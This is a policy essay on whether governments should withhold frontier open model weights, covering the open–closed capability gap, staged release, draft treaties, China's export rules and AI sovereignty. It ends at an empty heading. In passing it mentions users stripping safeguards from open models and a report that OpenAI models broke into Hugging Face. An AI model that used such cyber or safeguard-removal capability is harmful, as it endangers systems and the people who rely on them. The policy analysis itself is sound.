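The promise would also reduce the use of American open models by less than one might expect from the download figures. Models with fewer than ten billion parameters account for about three-quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked. In February 2026, six small models from Alibaba's Qwen3 series had about as many downloads as all the models from six competing developers combined, including OpenAI and Nvidia. These small models are far from the frontier, so a rule against publishing dangerous frontier weights would probably not affect most of them. Supporters of spreading American models can partly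 answer this point, because a small lead in quality can produce a large lead in use. Large models also account for a larger share of use on OpenRouter than of downloads. A country that never published its best models might gradually lose the rest of the market.

### Whether the benefits extend to the most dangerous models

The signatories want AI in factories, hospitals, farms and classrooms. They also say that most of this work needs efficient, specialised models, with frontier capability reserved for "genuine frontier problems". If so, a rule that withheld only the most dangerous weights would preserve most of the benefits they describe.

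Their claim about defence is harder to extend beyond software. Defenders with a capable model can find and repair holes in their software, sometimes before an attacker arrives, but Anthropic disputes that the same holds for biology, where defences can take years to build.

Lambert addressed a hard case in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, and gave only a few partners access. In Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, he guesses that running an open model of that kind might take around 100 advanced chips and cost $10,000 a day. The user would also need software tools to make it effective. If those figures are about right, the cost would stop most amateurs but not a foreign intelligence service or a successful criminal gang.

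He also relies on the lag between closed models and their open equivalents, which he puts at 6 to 18 months. Defenders can use the closed model to repair important software in that time. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, which is neutral on open models, similarly predicts that the takeover threat these models pose will stay limited if developers learn to align closed models and the closed models remain about six months ahead.

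This is a good reply to people who want to ban all open models, but it works only if the strongest models stay closed. If an American company published its best model as soon as it was ready, defenders would have no head start. The reply therefore supports publishing models some way behind the frontier, and a government could accept it while still promising to withhold the newest dangerous weights for a time.

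Lambert admits that cyber abuse may be a red line above which releasing weights becomes "morally grey", and he wants better ways to monitor specific abilities and, if necessary, regulate them. But he opposes a general ban and thinks a country that imposed one would lose its influence over open models, probably for good. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, wants the government to make safer open models a national priority, though he accepts that users can often remove their safeguards easily.

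### What the signatories stand to gain

Many of the companies that signed would profit from the policy they recommend. Forlini notes that Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and has more reason to want such models now that OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to rely less on its hardware. Replit builds its products on other companies' models and wants cheaper ones, and its president told Forlini that Chinese competition would put welcome pressure on prices. There are also fewer independent opinions than signatures. Wang found that one signatory, the American Innovators Network, is a lobbying group led by two other signatories, the investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator.

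OpenAI's signature is more surprising, since it earns its money from closed models. Forlini suggests the company may fear a government that decides which models companies can offer. OpenAI also gave up little by signing, because the letter doesn't commit any company to publish anything.

Supporters can reply that the other side has interests too. Closed developers would gain if Washington removed their free competitors, and Lambert makes this complaint about Anthropic. Some supporters have no model to sell. The non-profit Open Source Initiative, in *Openness Made All of This Possible*, argues that every AI system in the headlines exists because researchers shared their work. Artzi, a Cornell professor who also works for Google DeepMind, sees self-interest on every side but thinks the arguments about privacy, academic research and concentrated power are important. A company's motive doesn't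 make its argument wrong, but it is a reason to look for evidence from people who don't share that motive.

These interests also affect what Washington could promise. In Interconnects' *The White House's plan for open models & AI research*, Lambert explained in 2025 that few American companies publish open models because doing so has little business value. Brookings acknowledges that investors still put far less money into open-weight companies than into OpenAI and Anthropic. The leading closed developers are therefore likely to withhold their best weights anyway, for commercial reasons. Washington would give up almost nothing by promising other countries this restraint, but the promise would rest only on the companies' current business plans. A binding promise would require a rule, and OpenAI and Google have now joined a campaign against adopting one too soon.

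## The case for withholding the most capable weights

Anthropic did not sign Microsoft's letter, and some critics accused it of wanting a ban on open models to protect its business. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied this three days later in a post Anthropic published on July 27, 2026. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, wrote about the dangers of open models in August. Both give reasons to keep some weights private, but they ask for less than their critics suppose.

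### What Amodei and Brockman ask for

Amodei mainly fears that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than America's and use them to gain permanent military superiority or repress its own people. This fear has little to do with open weights, because the most dangerous model might be one that China trains in secret and gives only to its army and security services.

Open weights matter more to Amodei's secondary fear, which is that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models will have serious alignment problems (aims or behaviour their developers did not intend). An open model may be riskier in these cases because its developer can't easily guard, monitor or withdraw it. But Amodei thinks that barring American companies from using Chinese open models would not help, since legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be planning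 such attacks.

Amodei wants the law to require cyber, biological and alignment tests before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. The results would show whether open models are riskier, and he mentions early research that might make them safer. He does not ask developers to keep their most powerful weights private. But a mandatory test achieves little unless failing it has a consequence. Because nobody can recall released weights, the obvious consequence is that they stay private, though Amodei's proposal does not spell this out.

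Brockman wrote *The Defender’s Window* mainly for companies worried about hackers. OpenAI's models had recently broken into Hugging Face, and he admitted that OpenAI had underestimated what they could do. Earlier in the year, OpenAI had begun offering its strongest hacking capabilities only to trusted defenders. Other developers had then published open models only a few months behind, and Brockman expected the next one to "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". He did not name it, but his post linked to GLM-5.3, a Chinese model due at the end of August, as The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models’ cyber skills* noted.

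OpenAI had signed Microsoft's letter by then, and Brockman did not ask anyone to withhold GLM-5.3. He told companies to use the remaining time to repair their systems. As an example, he had ChatGPT inspect his personal website, where it found 13 weaknesses in about 15 minutes and spent about an hour fixing them. He thinks AI may eventually favour defenders, but the head start he wants companies to use exists only because the strongest models stayed closed. After the break-in, Epoch AI wrote that Claude Mythos and GPT-5.6 Sol were well above the earlier trend in hacking ability, and that no open model had yet matched them.

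### Why a mistaken release costs more than a mistaken delay

Nobody can recall published weights, so wrongly publishing a model is harder to correct than wrongly withholding one. If a developer withholds a harmless model, users miss its benefits only until the developer changes its mind, but the danger from publishing a harmful one lasts as long as anyone keeps a copy.

OpenAI, for example, misjudged how well its models could hack. Because it still held the weights when it discovered this, it could tighten the rules on those same models. If it had already published the weights, stricter rules would have protected people only from the next model.

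Whether to delay a release depends on how much harm the model could do, as well as how likely it is to be dangerous. Let p be the chance that the model is dangerous, H the harm that a delay would prevent if it is, and B the benefit users lose by waiting if it isn't. Delay is better when p × H is greater than (1 − p) × B. If p is 5 percent, H has to be more than 19 times B. A model that mostly drafts emails is unlikely to meet that condition, but delay might be justified even with p far below 5 percent if the model could help someone start a pandemic.

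Amodei's worry about biology amounts to a claim that H is large. He thinks a capable enough model might let people quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using widely available materials. He expects the defence to take years, even if it went as well as Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop Covid-19 vaccines. He therefore rejects the claim in Microsoft's letter that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He doesn't claim to have proved the opposite, so he wants tests.

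Testing on the day of release may also understate p. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) points out that people often find ways to get more capability out of a model after it is released. Any developer can test its model again as those methods appear, but only a developer that has withheld the weights can then restrict the model.

This argument holds only if waiting teaches the developer something or gives defenders time to prepare. H also shrinks if someone else is about to publish an equivalent model, and UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put open-weight models only four to seven months behind in hacking skill. Commey counts irreversibility as a cost of open release, separate from everyday misuse, but notes that controlled access can also cause lasting losses, for example if a government captures the provider or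 a failure cuts off every user at once.

### How much to withhold

The broadest rule would keep the weights of every frontier model private, regardless of test results. It is hard to find anyone who argues for exactly that. The nearest proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), MIRI's draft treaty to halt work on superintelligence. It would stop anyone from training new frontier models. Scher and colleagues would rather set limits by what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training it, so they limit the amount of computation used in training, which is easier to measure. The same reasoning could support withholding all frontier weights. Such a rule would be simple to apply, but it would also hold back many safe models.

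A narrower rule would withhold only models above a capability threshold. The thresholds OpenAI uses to decide on its own precautions show what such a rule might look like. A model reaches the company's "Critical" level for hacking if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and write working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol one level lower, at "High".

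A threshold would not restrict most open models, but developers would all have to use the same one. In 2025 they did not, as Özcan and colleagues describe. Anthropic judged that its closed model Claude Opus 4 might give serious help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. DeepSeek's open R1, updated that May, scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks, and anyone could download it. General benchmarks don't measure weapons skills, so R1 may not have been equally dangerous, but if it was, Anthropic's caution would have achieved little. A threshold also requires a test that accounts for users removing a model's safeguards, and such a test is hard to design.

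The third approach is to release a model in stages. Özcan and colleagues would keep most models open. If a frontier model crosses a safety threshold but has clear scientific value, they would let only vetted researchers download the weights, much as the UK Biobank shares medical data with approved scientists. Other researchers could experiment with the model in a sandbox without receiving its weights. They would not release a model at all if there were no safe way to do so, and they accept that most of the world might then never have access to some models.

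Vetted downloads don't fully solve the irreversibility problem. If one approved researcher leaks the file, it is as public as if the developer had posted it. A sandbox is safer because the weights stay where they are, but it rules out some of the research that people want weights for.

Developers can also stage a release by giving defenders the model first and publishing it later. Commey counts this as a success if defenders finish deploying their protection before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders deploy at an average rate of μ a year, attackers find substitutes at a rate of λ a year, and the public release comes after τ years, the chance of success is μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

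Commey assumes a λ of 0.95 for sophisticated attackers. If defenders need six months on average (μ = 2), a six-month head start succeeds about 52 percent of the time, and a one-year head start about 64 percent. If defenders need only three months, a six-month head start succeeds about 74 percent of the time. On these assumptions, a government would gain more by helping defenders halve their time than by doubling the head start. That fits Brockman's advice, although nobody has measured these rates.

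### What proposed agreements would do about weights

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want states to agree on a red line against publishing the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist. They draw on the Biological Weapons Convention, under which states gave up biological weapons. They want to keep these models away from terrorists, and they don't expect the United States to be the only country that has them. They would accept several responsible states holding dangerous models while the superpowers compete over chips and drones instead.

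Withholding the most capable weights is close to what the leading state would promise in a restraint bargain. Violations would also be easier to detect than in most arms control, because a developer that publishes weights breaks the rule in public and no inspector has to search for evidence. The hard part would be agreeing, before a model's release, that it is too capable to publish.

Scher and colleagues propose controlling training. Because countries can train models in secret, their draft requires inspectors and a register of AI chips. It would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b took about five times that many. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors.

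Scher and colleagues accept that their draft treaty can't stop people from using weights that are already public. It is meant only to prevent large changes to those models, by banning further training of more than 10^23 operations. Removing a model's refusals usually takes much less computation than that, so the treaty would allow it. This is tolerable only if no published model is very dangerous. Scher and colleagues therefore want the halt to begin before anyone trains a model that could cause a catastrophe simply by running, because controlling how people use models would require much more intrusive measures. If someone published such a model before the treaty took effect, the limits on training would not stop people from using it.

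Under the draft, members would generally deny AI chips to countries that stay out, and Scher and colleagues suggest that members could also cut those countries off from rented computing and hosted models. Public weights would mainly weaken the threat to cut off hosted models.

Amodei says in his post that testing would have to be global to work and that even the Chinese government would need to take part, though he does not propose a treaty. He thinks such cooperation may be possible on biological weapons, because preventing AI-assisted attacks is in China's interest too.

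### Closed developers profit from restraint

As Lambert complains, closed developers such as Anthropic would gain from rules that removed their free competitors. Amodei concedes that banning Chinese models would protect American AI companies, but says this was never his goal. The tests he favours would cover both open and closed models, and he welcomes industry proposals to exempt startups' and universities' less capable models.

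Even so, the same test could be harder for an open model to pass. A closed developer can point to its filters and customer monitoring, while an open developer has to assume that users will remove every protection they can. This difference in risk is real, but it also favours Anthropic. The Next Web suggests that Anthropic could sell access to a powerful model while refusing to publish its weights, and calls this position coherent but "extremely convenient".

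Self-interest can also lead a company to publish. In an October 2022 email that came out in a lawsuit, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the board that he wanted to release a model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers, and to do so before a competitor did. He said this would help discourage others from releasing similar models and make it harder for new efforts to get funding (quoted in Willison, 2026). A company's decision to publish or withhold is therefore weak evidence of its motives.

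Some people who want restraint have no model to sell, which helps their case. Scher and colleagues work for a non-profit research institute, and Özcan and colleagues work for a think tank in Brussels. Governments could also reduce the conflict of interest by having someone other than the developers run the tests.

Withholding weights would still leave a few companies with a great deal of power. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Amodei answered this concern with much the same point Artzi makes about the cost of computing. Amodei also said he wanted rules that "leave room for open-weights models" while dealing with their specific risks.

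### Thieves may take the weights anyway

If a foreign intelligence service can steal the weights, withholding them from publication may delay only honest users. *Towards Responsible Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) cites research that found no way at the time to secure weights against the most capable states, and warns that models that are better at hacking could make this harder.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang largely accept this. They think that protecting weights from a rival superpower would take years and drive away foreign researchers, including the Chinese nationals who make up at least a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies. They would settle for security that keeps out well-funded terrorists and stops employees from leaking weights on principle.

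They also argue that theft by a superpower may be much less dangerous than publication. A government that steals a model has reasons to keep it to itself, whereas publication gives it to everyone, including terrorist groups, who are far more likely to make biological weapons. Commey's model supports part of this argument, because in it a public release helps a capable state far less than it helps an amateur attacker who has almost no chance of finding a substitute.

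This reply works better for Amodei's secondary fear than for his main one. If China can steal the best American models, keeping them off the internet does little to preserve a military lead over China. The reply also assumes that the thief doesn't share the weights. An employee who posts them online does as much damage as an official release, so a government that promised to withhold weights would have to worry about engineers at its own companies as well as foreign spies.

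## The objection from other governments

A government that received an American offer of access would compare it with how Washington already treats AI models. The August 2026 framework spared open models the review that closed ones may face. American officials warn against Chinese open models and have reportedly considered banning them. In June the Commerce Department showed that it can cut foreigners off from the best American closed models. Together these look like a double standard, since Washington would ask other countries to depend on services it can switch off while it lets its own companies publish what they like and treats Chinese models as a threat.

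This objection is partly a prediction of how other countries would react. Chinese officials have raised parts of it, often in other disputes, and much of the rest comes from analysts and journalists.

### What Chinese officials have said

China's government has accused Washington of a double standard, but the accusation was about distillation. On September 8, 2026, three American security agencies accused Chinese companies of training their models on the outputs of American ones on an "industrial scale". The Chinese commerce ministry replied that the accusation had no basis in fact or law and was a "typical double standard". The foreign ministry's response was milder. Its spokesperson, Mao Ning, had not read the American reports but asked Washington to stop making unfounded accusations, according to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026).

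A complaint about national security comes closer to the charge. Opening the World AI Conference in Shanghai on July 17, President Xi Jinping asked countries to oppose stretching the idea of national security too far in AI and "placing one country's security over that of others" (*Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, 2026). In October the US government ordered its agencies to stop using DeepSeek's tools, and Xinhua's *China slams U.S. ban on DeepSeek AI tools* (2026) reported that Mao again objected to overstretching national security.

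Xi did not say which country he meant. Stanciuc (2026), in *Xi tells World AI Conference no single country should monopolise AI*, interpreted the speech as a criticism of American export controls and an appeal to developing countries. That reading is plausible, but it is a journalist's interpretation. Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, likewise treat China's diplomacy at a United Nations meeting in May as part of a contest with Washington.

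The official record on open weights is thinner. When Xinhua reported the August exemption for American open models, it quoted no Chinese official and made no accusation. The harshest comments on the reported plan to ban Chinese open models came from academics and industry experts, who told the state-run Global Times that the plan showed American anxiety about losing a technological monopoly (Zhang (2026), in *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety*).

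Washington could answer a complaint about sanctions by lifting them, but Xi's complaint is about who decides what counts as a security risk, and a restraint bargain would have to settle that for every model it covered. Beijing has still been willing to negotiate despite its objections. In September the two governments set up a dialogue and an incident channel for advanced AI, as AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) noted.

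### China promotes open models and is preparing to restrict some of them

In the same speech, Xi urged countries to "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing". He promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training programmes over five years and access for 30 countries to an AI weather-warning system. He did not ask them to limit their own AI in return. An American offer that required such limits would have to compete with Xi's.

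China also has selfish reasons to support open weights. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) argues that open release helps make up for a shortage of computing power, which leading Chinese AI founders say has left the country about two years behind the United States. Open release also gives Chinese chipmakers a model to tune their hardware for, and it takes advantage of Washington's lack of legal tools for regulating published weights.

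Chinese President Xi Jinping called for early-warning and emergency-response systems to keep AI under human control. Beijing also worries that models like Anthropic's Mythos could make cyberattacks much more powerful, according to AsiaOne.

The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) points out that openness and security become harder to reconcile as Chinese models approach the frontier. Moonshot released Kimi K3 the day before Xi spoke, and within a day it had overtaken Anthropic's Fable 5 on a well-known coding leaderboard. Once a Chinese company publishes such a model, neither Beijing nor Washington can recall it.

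In early July Reuters reported that China's commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai over the previous month to discuss restricting foreign access to the country's most advanced models. Two of its three anonymous sources said the talks covered open models as well as closed ones (The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026)). The restrictions might apply only to future models, and it was unclear whether they would take effect. Two sources also said officials were deeply worried that Washington might use Mythos against Chinese interests.

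Reuters reported on a May meeting of Chinese legal experts, summarised in an official court journal, that hints at what Chinese restrictions on open models might look like. The experts proposed three tiers. Developers of basic open tools would only have to file a notice, more advanced technology would go through a security review, and the most sensitive frontier models would stay unpublished or inside China. Cheung and Wang think Beijing is converging on this system.

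A draft rule that followed on October 16 would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's list of prohibited and restricted exports. It would prohibit exports of the core technologies of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve defence or core government work (Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026)). It would also ban exports of AI that generates malicious code and restrict exports of tools that find software vulnerabilities (EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026)). Public consultation ran until November 15, but exporters had to start registering certain transfers immediately.

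The draft would restrict open models less than the July talks suggested. AsiaOne reported that the draft would exempt technology that is already public, including through open-source releases, and simplify licensing for other open-source exports. Foreigners could also keep using Chinese models through apps and hosted services.

The draft could restrain open weights only if publishing a new model's weights counts as an export, which is open to interpretation. A developer would then need a licence first, and Beijing could refuse one. Otherwise, a developer could take restricted technology outside the rules by publishing it. Fedasiuk (2026), in *The Looming Closure of China’s AI Frontier*, had predicted two weeks earlier that China's most powerful models would not stay freely downloadable. The draft is some evidence for that prediction but doesn't confirm it.

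China's complaint about double standards is weaker because China promotes open source abroad while deciding which of its own models to keep at home. But this is also a reason to think a bargain is possible, since a government that already wants to withhold its most sensitive models would give up less by promising to do so.

### Why governments want a model they can keep

Most governments have no frontier developer to protect. Many of them worry about depending on foreign technology, a concern they discuss as AI sovereignty. *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) defines AI sovereignty as a range of strategies for increasing a country's ability to make its own decisions about AI. In the paper's examples, an army that analyses its data on a foreign company's servers may leak intelligence, and few countries would want an adversary's technology to manage their power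 grid. Governments also want models that handle their languages and follow their laws.

A downloaded model helps with all of these, and no foreign president can switch it off. The June cut-off made that last advantage easy to advertise. Lawfare treats three events that followed as responses to American policy. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 a day after the cut-off and promised customers borderless access. The next day, Rio de Janeiro's city government published an open model built on Alibaba's Qwen. In Japan, Sakana marketed a model as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". The cut-off may explain the marketing and perhaps the timing, but a model takes more than a day or two to build, so the demand for independence must be older.

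Researchers at Stanford and the Carnegie Endowment discussed the reaction with outside experts that same month and presented their conclusions in *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo from Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance. Washington had acted because it thought the models were dangerous, but foreign observers mostly noticed that it had a "kill switch". The memo suggests that a deal is still possible. Open models may meet most of a country's needs, but it might want the best closed models for a few special purposes, and Washington could offer assured access to those in exchange for safety commitments.

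The memo also gives reasons to doubt that such a deal would work. Many countries do not see the United States as a credible long-term partner, so they would want some way to retaliate if it broke its promise. India has data that American companies want, and Brazil has energy. A country with neither has little to bargain with. Even a strong threat may work only once, because after a country cuts off its minerals or its market, American companies will look for other suppliers and customers.

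Open weights also protect a country by limiting what it loses if it is cut off from American models. Suppose hosted access to the best American model is worth 100 to Brazil and the best downloadable model is worth 80. If Washington cuts Brazil off, Brazil loses 20 rather than the 100 it would lose with nothing to download. The downloadable model makes the American offer less valuable but also safer to accept.

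The restraint bargain would ask Brazil to accept that leading states will withhold the most capable weights, and so to give up future fallbacks in exchange for a promise of access. If Washington then broke the promise, Brazil would have only older or weaker models. A government that already doubts American promises would see this as giving up its protection against the United States. Withholding only models above a high capability threshold would ease the problem, because Brazil could still download good models and would lose less if Washington broke its promise.

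### Downloads create dependence too

Weights are only one part of what a country needs for AI. Tanner and colleagues conclude that almost no country can be fully independent in AI, because the minerals, chips, data centres and skilled people are spread across the world and a few suppliers control key parts. They recommend "managed interdependence", in which a government works out where it depends on others and finds a second supplier where it can. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft fund Brookings, which published the study, and they benefit from a conclusion that favours trade over self-sufficiency. But the point about chips holds, because a downloaded model cannot run without hardware.

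A second article in Lawfare compares Chinese open models with the cheap telecoms equipment China supplied to Africa. Ethiopia became dependent on its network and needed years, and another Chinese supplier, to regain bargaining power. The article argues that free weights could similarly draw countries into buying the Chinese products around them. The comparison is imperfect, because a country can move a downloaded model to another company's servers far more easily than it can replace a phone network. But once its engineers had built habits and tools around one family of models, switching to another would still be difficult.

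The European think tank CFG, which wants Europe to build its own open models, raises the same worry in its *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy*. It warns that adopting Chinese models uncritically "simply substitutes one dependency for another", and notes that Singapore's national AI programme builds on Qwen.

A country that relies on downloaded models also depends on developers continuing to publish them. It can keep the model it has, but the developer and, increasingly, the developer's government decide whether it gets the next one. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* therefore presents China's October draft as an issue for other countries' AI sovereignty. If Beijing does block open releases, the Chinese alternative will look more like the American one, with foreigners using the best models through services they do not control. That would weaken the double-standard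 charge without making Washington's promise more reliable.

### Whether unequal risk could justify unequal treatment

Washington could reply that it treats models differently because they pose different risks. Hedlin notes that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, so even a neutral limit on open weights would currently affect China most. Such a limit could still be fair if Washington's distinctions between models match the differences in risk.

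One version of the reply concerns who holds the model. Amodei's main fear in his Anthropic post is that authoritarian governments will have powerful AI. That would be a reason to keep advanced chips from them, but not to treat published American weights more leniently than published Chinese ones, because Beijing can download both.

Another version concerns the models themselves. CFG reports that OpenAI delayed its open-weight release for extra safety tests, and that DeepSeek and Alibaba followed with comparable models without presenting equivalent evaluations. This is a real difference between the developers, but an untested model is not necessarily dangerous. To show that the risks differ, testers would have to run the same tests on American and Chinese models with their safeguards removed, since any user can remove them. They would also need to publish enough for Brazilian or Indian experts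 to check the results. Open weights make checking easier, because anyone with the hardware can repeat the tests.

The ban on DeepSeek in American agencies needs less evidence to justify it, because a government may reasonably be cautious about what runs on its own computers. China has gone much further. Tanner and colleagues recount how its restrictions drove out Google and Yahoo. The American ban would be stronger evidence for the charge if Washington pressed other governments to copy it while asking them to trust American models.

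The August exemption is the hardest part to defend on these grounds. If it was granted because open models are less capable, it should end for any model, American or Chinese, that crosses a stated capability threshold. Foreign governments cannot check whether the framework includes such a threshold, because the framework is secret.

Good evidence might still not persuade many governments. The Stanford memo finds that safety commitments about catastrophic risks mean little in countries that worry more about lost jobs and slow development. It suggests this could change if widely available models caused serious harm across borders, such as failures in critical infrastructure.

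## How long withheld weights stay valuable

Both sides of the debate over open weights accept that the most capable models are usually closed and that open models follow. They disagree about whether this delay, called the open–closed gap, is long enough to make an American promise to withhold weights worth anything. Researchers have measured the gap on many kinds of task, and most of their estimates for 2026 fall between two and ten months.

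### Hacking

In a July 2026 study, UK AISI gave models 70 short hacking tasks. A data analyst could do the easiest, while the hardest usually require a specialist with more than ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as the best closed models from February at all four levels of difficulty, so it was four months behind. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched a closed model five months older.

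UK AISI also tested whether models could carry out a whole attack unaided. One test was a 32-step break-in to a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. UK AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has few such networks, and because a model that stalls may be good at hacking but bad at sticking to a long plan. Together, the two kinds of test give a gap of 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. The true gap may be slightly shorter, since the testers made no special effort to get the best out of the open models.

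AISI's December follow-up, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), found that the gap had broadly held. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out in November, did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, from June, on three new networks with stronger security.

The research group Epoch AI estimated a slightly longer lag of six to seven months. Its hacking index combines about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model can write working attacks, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put the open-weight model GLM-5.3 at 160 on this index, between the closed models GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), but warn that some scores come from only a few tests. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* counted back from October to those two closed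 models. But GLM-5.3 came out in August, and counting from then gives four or five months, which is close to UK AISI's result.

### Why some tests give two months and others ten

The choice of date matters just as much on tests of general ability. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses an index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis to find when a closed model first reached each open model's score. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4. By December 3 it was 93 days behind, because a month had passed without a better open model appearing.

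Estimates also depend on what counts as catching up. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, Epoch AI took the best open model available and looked for the most recent date on which the best closed model was not clearly better. Because test scores are uncertain, it recalculated them many times from random samples of the results, and counted the open model as level if it beat the closed one in at least 5 percent of the recalculations. The average gap was four months by this standard, and six if the open model's estimated score had to be higher than the closed model's.

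Epoch AI thinks its method may understate the gap. Leading companies do not always release their best models, and open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers train harder for the public ones. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones, across 17 benchmarks. The gap can be even longer on unusual tasks. In 2025, *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reported that open models had still not matched OpenAI's o1 after 11 months on WeirdML, a set of odd machine-learning problems. A government that wants help drafting letters will probably find a free substitute sooner than one that needs a model for a rare or difficult task.

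A model can be close behind in one field and far behind in another. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind on Raschka's general index when its weights came out. In a joint British and American assessment of hacking ability, it scored 32.2 percent, while top American models averaged 76.2 percent (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

Whether open or closed models score higher can depend even on the scoring rule. In one benchmark, models read reports about attackers and write rules for detecting them. On one stage, the median open model beat the median closed one, 0.63 to 0.43. *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026) used different metrics for the same stage, and the closed models led, 0.70 to 0.63.

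The gap between open and closed models moves in jumps, so it is hard to say whether it is closing. *How far behind is open-source AI?* puts it at 9.8 months when DeepSeek published V3 in December 2024. A month later DeepSeek published R1, which Raschka puts only 130 days behind. Closed models jump too. Epoch AI estimates that Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend in hacking. Trend lines are therefore poor guides. In June 2026, Doubleword's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* extended the trend in the shrinking gap on one Artificial Analysis index and projected that it would reach zero on that date. On that day, Raschka measured a gap of 93 days on a related index.

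There appears to be no public estimate, in months, of closed models' lead over open ones in dangerous biology, and UK AISI says that its hacking results cannot be applied to other abilities. Models' scores on medical tests are a poor substitute. On cancer treatment decisions, *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) gave the closed Claude Sonnet 4.6 a score of 0.372 and the open GLM-5.1 0.325. These scores show a lead but not how long it lasted, and advising on cancer has little to do with making a weapon.

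### What the gap does to an offer of access

Hosted access is worth less in a restraint bargain when the gap is shorter. Suppose hosted access to a new American model is worth b more per month to Brazil than the best model it can already download, until an equivalent open model appears after G months. The total advantage is then b × G. If G is 10 months, the top of UK AISI's range for 2025, Brazil gains 10b. If G is 4 months, the bottom of the 2026 range, it gains 4b, which is 60 percent less.

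Delayed access makes the benefit to Brazil fall more steeply as G shrinks. If Brazil gets access three months after the model comes out, its advantage lasts only G − 3 months. Its benefit is then 7b when G is 10 and b when G is 4, a drop of 86 percent. Some delay is likely if foreign governments are not among the trusted partners who get early access. On Raschka's index, a country that received Claude Fable 5.1 three months late would have got it about four weeks after it could download Kimi K3.1 Pro.

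The measured gaps are also much shorter than the average wait of 17 months implied by the rate that Commey assumed for defenders.

### Whose release comes first

G ends when the first equivalent open model appears, whether American or foreign. Suppose foreign developers will publish one at month 6. If American companies would otherwise have published at month 3, American restraint raises G from 3 to 6 months and adds 3b to the value of access. If they would have published at month 9, restraint adds nothing, because the foreign model would already have ended G at month 6.

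Delay also makes the offer's value depend more on American restraint. If American companies would otherwise have published the weights at month 3 and Brazil gets access three months late, the offer is worth 3b with American restraint and nothing without it.

American open models currently usually trail the best Chinese ones. On December 3 the leading American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the frontier on Raschka's index, against 93 for China's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Stopping Amazon from publishing Ergo would have added nothing to the value of access to closed models, because a better Chinese model was already available. Restraint by the leading closed developers matters most. If Anthropic published its best model on launch day, G would be zero, so a promise that it won't preserves the whole wait for a Chinese equivalent. But Brazil might not give much in return for that promise,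 since Anthropic would probably keep its weights private anyway.

American restraint would be worth more if China also withheld weights, as its draft export rules might require. Raschka's figures can be read as a Chinese release at month 3 and an American one at month 6. Suppose, again only for illustration, that a country that withholds weights delays its release until month 12.

| Who holds back | First open release | Value of access |
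|---|---|---|
| Neither country | Month 3, Chinese | 3b |
| United States only | Month 3, Chinese | 3b |
| China only | Month 6, American | 6b |
| Both countries | Month 12 | 12b |

In this example, American restraint adds nothing while China keeps publishing, but adds 6b once China stops. That fits Lambert's view that only a global agreement could put a ceiling on open models. One difficulty in getting such an agreement is that China would make access to American models more valuable by holding back, so Beijing would presumably want something in return.

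The two release dates may be linked. Chinese developers have built on the design of American open models, so withholding American weights might also delay some Chinese releases, though nobody has measured by how much.

### What the arithmetic leaves out

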